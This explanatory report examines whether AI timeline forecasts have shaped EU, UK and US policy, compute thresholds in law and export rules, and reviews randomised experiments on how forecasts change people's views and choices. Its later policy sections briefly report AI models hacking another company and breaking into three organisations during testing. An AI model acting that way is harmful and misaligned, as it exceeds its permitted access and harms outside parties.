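Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90% of its current seven-year budget in advance, and the flexible part was worth less than 4%. She also cited the pandemic, floods and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as reasons for change. Straight after giving the date, she said it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She was using the forecast to show how quickly forecasts go out of date, so her argument did not depend on the new date being right.

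The Commission proposed the next budget that July, and von der Leyen put it at €2 trillion and called it "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. It starts in 2028, so it could hardly have been preparation for something she expected in 2026. Her May speech did promise a fund for strategic industries, but it gave no date and listed AI alongside space, defence and clean technology. No budget line appears to have depended on her forecast.

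Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that such speculation has nevertheless influenced policy. Kris Shrishak works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and both endorsed the case against von der Leyen's statement. Some of the costs they list do little to support their argument. The European Commission could want a chatbot for its civil servants, at about €7 million over three years, without believing in human-level AI, and it paid for most of the cloud services behind the chatbot before 2025. Their better example is the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which came out six weeks before the speech.

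In that plan, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It gave footnotes for its figures on start-ups and on companies' use of AI, but not for this forecast. In the next paragraphs, it explained why Europe needs "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Europe's best existing centres have up to 25,000. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories.

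The AGI sentence appears next to a large spending proposal. But von der Leyen had announced the €20 billion in Paris two months earlier, and xAI had built a 100,000-chip cluster in Tennessee in 2024, so that figure was not a projection. The proposal did assume that leading models would keep needing more computing power, but someone who expected only better chatbots could have assumed the same. The Commission also wanted to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, arguing that Europe lagged behind America and China and depended too much on foreign suppliers.

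### Britain's twentyfold target

In January 2025 the British government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written at ministers' request. Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, at least 20 times by 2030. A footnote gives the underlying assumption that the computing power AI needs will keep growing fourfold every year. Clifford named no source for this rate, but Epoch AI had measured a similar one for the largest models.

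Fourfold annual growth for five years is an increase of about 1,000 times (4⁵), so the trend alone does not explain the twentyfold figure, which covers only a little over two years of such growth. Clifford also applied a practical test, that researchers should be able to train several AI models a year. Still, the trend probably affected the size of the request. If he had expected needs to grow by half each year, they would have risen about 7.6 times by 2030, and he could not have described a twentyfold expansion as having to "run to stand still".

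A forecast in a second footnote mattered more to the Treasury. Clifford assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing power. Twenty times the capacity would then cost 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as much as the original capacity. If a pound bought only four times as much computing power, it would cost five times as much.

Ministers accepted the target the same day, on the ground that "compute needs grow", in their response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In July 2025 they put money behind it. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set aside more than £1 billion to go from 21 exaFLOPS to 420 by 2030. (An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.)

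Clifford's recommendation to increase computing capacity twentyfold did not specify a baseline. Capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 to 21 in 2025, according to a progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). A twentyfold increase would mean 40 exaFLOPS from the 2024 level or 420 from the 2025 level, so the choice of baseline made a roughly tenfold difference to the target.

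In the same roadmap's introduction, ministers made a much larger projection, that demand for computing power at the frontier of AI would increase 10,000 times by the end of the decade. They gave no source for this figure, which is about ten times what Clifford's growth rate would produce in five years. It resembles an Epoch AI estimate from August 2024 that by 2030 companies could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4. If the figure came from that estimate, somebody mistook what would be feasible for a forecast of demand, and moved the starting date from GPT-4's training in 2022 to 2025. The mistake would have been harmless, because the roadmap's target came from the other footnote.

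This is the best example of trend data entering a national spending decision, but the trend alone cannot explain the decision. In August 2024, when the growth trend was much the same, the same government had shelved £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Clifford also gave reasons that don't depend on the trend. He wrote that the risks of underinvesting seemed "much greater" than those of overinvesting, and that Britain would benefit even if AI progress slowed. Sundar Pichai had defended Alphabet's spending to analysts in very similar terms six months earlier.

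The British government still had the 420 target in January 2026, when Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI was at its latest. It had no reason to change the target, which was based on how fast computing needs were growing. Forecasters had moved their dates for reasons other than an end to that growth.

### What American strategies left out

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, but gave no date for AGI. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies under defence law, but it named no sum. Congress did not set up the programme. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's goal was to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI.

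If national policy rested on AI 2027, as Marcus said, the most likely place to see its influence would be *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan proposes more than 90 actions but gives no date for human-level AI. It calls for faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI, and it treats the slow adoption of existing systems as a serious problem. Like AI 2027, it describes a race with China, but that theme is much older than the scenario.

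### Computing thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI models above a certain size have to set a threshold, which involves guessing about future models. They have mostly measured size by the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Rule | Threshold | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
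| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10²⁵ | Applied to new models from August 2025 |
| US chip-export rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Trump's administration withdrew it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Applied from January 2026 |

EU law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, explains that the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

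The public record of the AI Act's drafting suggests that existing products influenced its rules for general-purpose models more than forecasts did, and none of the decisions described here required a view about when AGI would arrive. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for such models. The European Parliament added some in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular. That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules, and negotiators compromised by putting the heaviest duties on only the largest models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission later explained that this threshold would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It also exempted every European model, which must have made the compromise easier to accept.

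Biden's order came closer to being a forecast, because its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations was aimed at the next generation of models. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and no known model had reached the threshold in October 2023. With fourfold growth each year, the largest model would take five times as many calculations as GPT-4, enough to reach the threshold, after a little over a year. The first models that probably crossed it, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The order had some effect before then, because Biden's officials had asked companies to report their plans as well as their finished models.

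Once a threshold is law, two trends give opposite reasons to change it. If the largest models grow fourfold a year, then after two years a model that only just crosses the threshold is a sixteenth of the size of the largest, and the law covers many more companies than lawmakers intended. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by about two thirds a year. An ability that took 10²⁶ calculations would then take about 10²⁵ two years later, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The EU's lawmakers allowed the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, but did not write either projection into the law.

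### The chip-export rule

A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a regulation that limited exports of AI chips, with some limits rising on a schedule. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion let 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely and kept existing bans on China and Russia. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 of these chips over the following years. Approved companies from those countries could buy more, under limits that rose over time to about 320,000.

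Setting limits of this kind requires a projection of how many chips training will need. If officials expected the largest training runs in 2027 to need a million chips, they could set an allowance of 320,000 to keep those runs in America and allied countries. But if developers could do the same training with 100,000, that allowance would be far too generous. The rule also restricted exports of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best model already free to download. That exemption would have depended on actual releases rather than a forecast.

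On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so the schedule had no chance to affect anything. The administration said the rule would stifle American innovation and offend friendly countries. AI 2027 had been published less than six weeks earlier. In its scenario, America's lead over China depends heavily on having more chips, so an official guided by it would have had reason to keep or tighten the limits, though one who wanted the whole world to depend on American chips could have read it and dropped them. The administration gave no sign that a forecast had influenced its decision.

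### Orders about models that already existed

Trump's administration became much stricter a year later. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators called the power it used an "infrequently used authority". The reason was national security, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic and its partners had said that Mythos could search huge amounts of code by itself, find unknown security flaws and combine them into an attack. The department could act on those claims without any opinion about AGI.

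Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described White House plans to put the most advanced AI models through safety evaluations, which critics feared officials would use to punish "woke" AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump also signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of such models and early government access to them.

Forecasters had also moved their dates earlier that spring, but comparing the two decisions helps separate the effect of forecasts from that of the models' abilities. When the administration withdrew the chip rule in May 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028. When it restricted Anthropic's models, his date was about 2029, even after the April revision. The government was therefore less restrictive when the best-known forecast was more alarming. By the time of the restriction, a company had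 a model with dangerous abilities. This is better evidence than a quotation, but it is only one comparison, and officials may have been listening to other forecasters.

Forecasts may still have prepared people to react. A year before the order, Vance had said that AI 2027 made him worry about a world without cybersecurity, which is close to the threat Mythos posed. An official who had imagined such a model might have acted faster when one appeared. Only the Commerce Department's internal papers could show whether this happened.

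Europe responded as much to the American order as to the model. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the Commission treated the episode as another reason for Europe to have its own technology. Before the order, the EU had been negotiating for its cybersecurity agency to use Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, members of the Parliament had also called for investment in European alternatives to the model. Being suddenly unable to use the model gave Europeans a much more concrete argument for spending than the forecast of when AI would match human reasoning, which von der Leyen had used as an example in a speech.

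The EU's new enforcement team is less clearly a response to events. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff for its AI Office, to monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) linked the announcement to two incidents. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and on the same day Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

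But the 2024 AI Act had already set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission needed inspectors by then whatever happened in July, and it could not have arranged 38 posts in a few days. Mythos did, however, lead politicians to ask whether there were enough inspectors. After the first revelations about the model, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked how many officials worked on advanced AI. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*, the answer was that just over 40 of the AI Office's staff of about 140 were in its safety unit.

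The OpenAI incident gave the senators who wrote about the Anthropic order a second argument. They said the government could not be "passive as these capabilities emerge", but also objected to how it had acted. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in the copy from Senator Gillibrand's office, called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it would push customers towards Chinese models that anyone can download.

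## Experiments on whether forecasts change minds and choices

Researchers can show different forecasts to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their choices, whereas they can't repeat von der Leyen's budget speech with a different date in it. The groups see the same news about AI capabilities, so that news can't explain a difference between them. Some differences will still be due to chance, but these tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

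### Changing only the date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of timeline forecasts. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read that job losses from "transformative AI" would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060. They then measured people's concern about job losses and their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

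In general, an earlier date did not make people more worried or more supportive of any of these policies, even when it was 34 years earlier. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read forecasts of job losses, those people were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that split people evenly, a comparison of two groups that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points, but would usually miss a difference of 4 points.

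People may also not have believed the dates. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how much workers in the United States and Japan changed their minds after reading an expert estimate. Some read that AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and others read 47%. Indeed Hiring Lab, whose researchers took part, reports that Japanese workers raised their one-year expectations by only about 0.03 points for each point by which the estimate exceeded them. At that rate, the 33-point gap between the two estimates would have moved the groups' one-year expectations apart by about one point. Workers changed their longer-term expectations more.

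Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement also became more willing to use AI at work, but American workers did not. The estimates had no date, and Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" where the original studies had used the weaker term "exposed" to automation.

### Predictions about jobs and demonstrations of AI

Forecasts about a person's own job may matter more than forecasts about the whole economy. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation's likely effects on work, which made them less concerned.

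*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. This raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. But the statements also promised policies, so readers may have been responding to the promises as well as the predictions.

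Battiston and colleagues then offered people a real petition to sign. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Experiments that measure only intentions could therefore greatly overstate what people will do.

Other researchers have randomised whether people see what AI can do, rather than whether they see a forecast. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a language model perform the most frequent core task of their own occupation. This changed their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet they supported more generous social policy. Seeing or using AI can evidently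 change policy preferences without any forecast, though the two experiments differ on which preferences change.

### Managers and employers

Managers control budgets, so their reactions are more relevant to investment. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). One covered evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

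The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already thought well of AI. The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to put about two thirds of those who saw it below the control group's average. They also became less inclined to hire. If managers acted on those intentions, a forecast that AI will soon replace office workers would delay that replacement, an example of counterperformativity.

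German tax advisers reacted differently. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, gave randomly chosen advisers expert estimates of the share of work in their profession that computers could already do. The estimate for tax clerks was 100%, and nearly all the advisers had guessed lower. Those who saw the estimates for all four occupations covered raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. Advisers who received the information expected higher revenue and profits, and more of them planned to train staff and adopt AI.

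The results may differ because of who benefits from automation. Three quarters of the advisers were self-employed and could expect to keep the profits, while many of the managers in the other experiment would have been automating their own teams for someone else's benefit. The experiments also presented different information, with the advisers seeing figures about tasks and the managers a video about lost jobs.

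Brüll and colleagues also checked job advertisements and found no change in how many the informed firms posted. The advisers' hiring plans had not changed either, so this result doesn't show a failure to carry them out. The experts' figures described existing technology, so the experiment tested beliefs about automation rather than a timeline forecast.

No experiment appears to have given investors AI forecasts and then followed their trades. Such an experiment is feasible, because researchers have already done this with other information. In *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026), researchers told half of the participants, all customers of an online bank, that past market returns were almost no help in predicting later ones. Months later, during the Covid crash, customers who had expected falls to reverse bought significantly fewer shares if they had received this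 information.

### Italian firms and inflation

The best evidence that information can change business decisions comes from the Bank of Italy's quarterly survey of about 1,000 firms. From 2012 the bank told a random two thirds of them the latest inflation rate before asking what they expected inflation to be. It asked the others the same question without the figure. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2018), in *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions*, then compared what the two groups did.

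When the reported rate was one percentage point higher, informed firms expected inflation over the next year to be about 0.6 points higher. Coibion and colleagues calculated that a firm whose expected inflation rose by one point because of the information cut its employment by about 0.5% after six months and 1% after a year. It also briefly raised its prices slightly. In the published version, Coibion and colleagues (2020) added that firms reduced their capital too, which is the closest parallel to a data-centre budget.

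Comparing firms' expectations with their later hiring, without using the random assignment, showed a much weaker relationship. Confounding can therefore hide a belief's influence as well as exaggerate it.

The firms received a past inflation rate, not a forecast. Every firm has some use for an inflation figure, but managers have no routine use for a predicted date of AGI. The effect on expectations faded within six months unless the bank repeated the information, which it did every quarter for years. An experiment that shows people an AI forecast once will therefore probably understate the effect of years of news coverage.

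### Voters and election forecasts

Election forecasts are a closer match in content, because they give the probability of a future event that the audience can influence. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) first tested how people understand these forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as a probability of winning. A projected vote share of 55% was equivalent to an 87% chance of victory. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the probability expected 64.6%.

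In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote, which improved their team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when the forecast gave one team a 70% chance of winning instead of 50%, and 6.9 points lower when it gave one team a 90% chance. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

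With the petitions, people's stated intentions exaggerated what they would do. In the first experiment, by contrast, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, and their answers showed little of the effect that appeared once voting cost money. Survey answers about AI budgets could therefore be wrong in either direction.

Westwood and colleagues also describe an accidental test. On election night in 2018, a fault in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Betting odds on a Republican win then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points. This is close to an ideal test of whether forecasts move prices, because the forecast changed by mistake. But the mistake was giving too much weight to partial vote counts, and traders could have made the same mistake without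 looking at the forecast.

### Too few executives to randomise

No researcher could randomise what the chief executives of the five biggest data-centre builders read, and the results would prove little even if all five agreed to take part. If a researcher gave two of them a forecast with an early AI date and the other three a forecast with a late one, the two with the early date would be the two biggest spenders one time in ten by chance, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. The companies also watch one another, so a forecast that influenced Meta would soon affect Alphabet.

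Legislators are more numerous but hard to reach. Only 129 state legislators answered the AI policy survey used in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Researchers can, however, email all of them. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff describe sending AI policy emails to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others only described the organisation sending them. The Schiffs report in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that stories engaged the offices as much as expert information did.

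A similar email could contain an early or a late AI date, and researchers could check which legislators later sponsored an AI bill. But most offices would not read the email. Suppose 20% of legislators would sponsor such a bill anyway, and an early date would raise that to 25% among those who read the email. If one office in five reads it, the overall rise is one percentage point. Detecting that would take about 25,000 offices in each group, several times the number that exist.

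Briefing people in person solves the attention problem. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators on four bills each, chosen at random from 16. He could then compare each legislator's briefed and unbriefed bills, which gave him about 1,200 observations. This comparison works less well for AI timelines, because a legislator who hears a date while discussing one AI bill will remember it when the next one comes up.

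### A feasible experiment with firms

Ordinary firms are the most promising subjects. They don't build data centres, but they buy AI services, and the cloud companies cite that demand when they explain their spending. A central bank or statistics office could add the experiment to a survey it already runs:

1. Ask each firm when it expects AI to be able to do most office work, and record its spending on software and computing over the past year.
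2. Give every firm the same short description of what current AI systems can do.
3. Tell a random half that one published forecast puts the chance of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Tell the other half that AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047.
4. Ask again when the firm expects such AI, and repeat the forecast every quarter.
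5. After a year, compare the two groups' actual spending, then show every firm both forecasts.

Both forecasts are real, so nobody has to deceive the firms. But they come from different sources and define advanced AI differently, so firms might respond to the source or the definition rather than the date. Leaving out the forecasters' names, as Aoki and colleagues did, would help with the difference in sources. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) offers another solution, because the same experts made forecasts for different speeds of progress. If progress is rapid, they expect the American economy to grow by about 4% a year and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. A firm could learn from those forecasts what rapid progress would mean, but not when to expect it.

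The number of firms needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of spending across firms and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect of size δ. Merritt and colleagues moved managers' intentions by up to half a standard deviation. If a fifth of such an effect survived into actual spending, δ would be 0.1σ, and

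n = 2 × 7.84 × 100 = 1,568.

A firm's spending last year predicts much of its spending this year, so controlling for it reduces the number of firms the experiment needs. If the correlation between the two years is 0.7, the experiment needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many firms, or about 800 in each group. Allowing for a fifth to drop out during the year, it should start with 2,000 firms. That is about twice as many as the Italian survey reaches each quarter, so two or three countries might have to run the experiment jointly.

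If the response rate matched the Italian survey's, about 45%, the organisers would have to approach some 4,400 firms. Brüll and colleagues got 1,736 usable answers from more than 80,000 email addresses, and at that rate the organisers would need more than 90,000 addresses. This difference in response rates is the main reason to use an official survey. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many firms in either case.

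If spending does not change, the second question about dates helps explain why. If firms had changed their expected dates but still spent the same, the experiment would be good evidence that timelines have little influence on ordinary companies' AI budgets. If they had not changed their dates either, it would show only that they did not believe the forecast.
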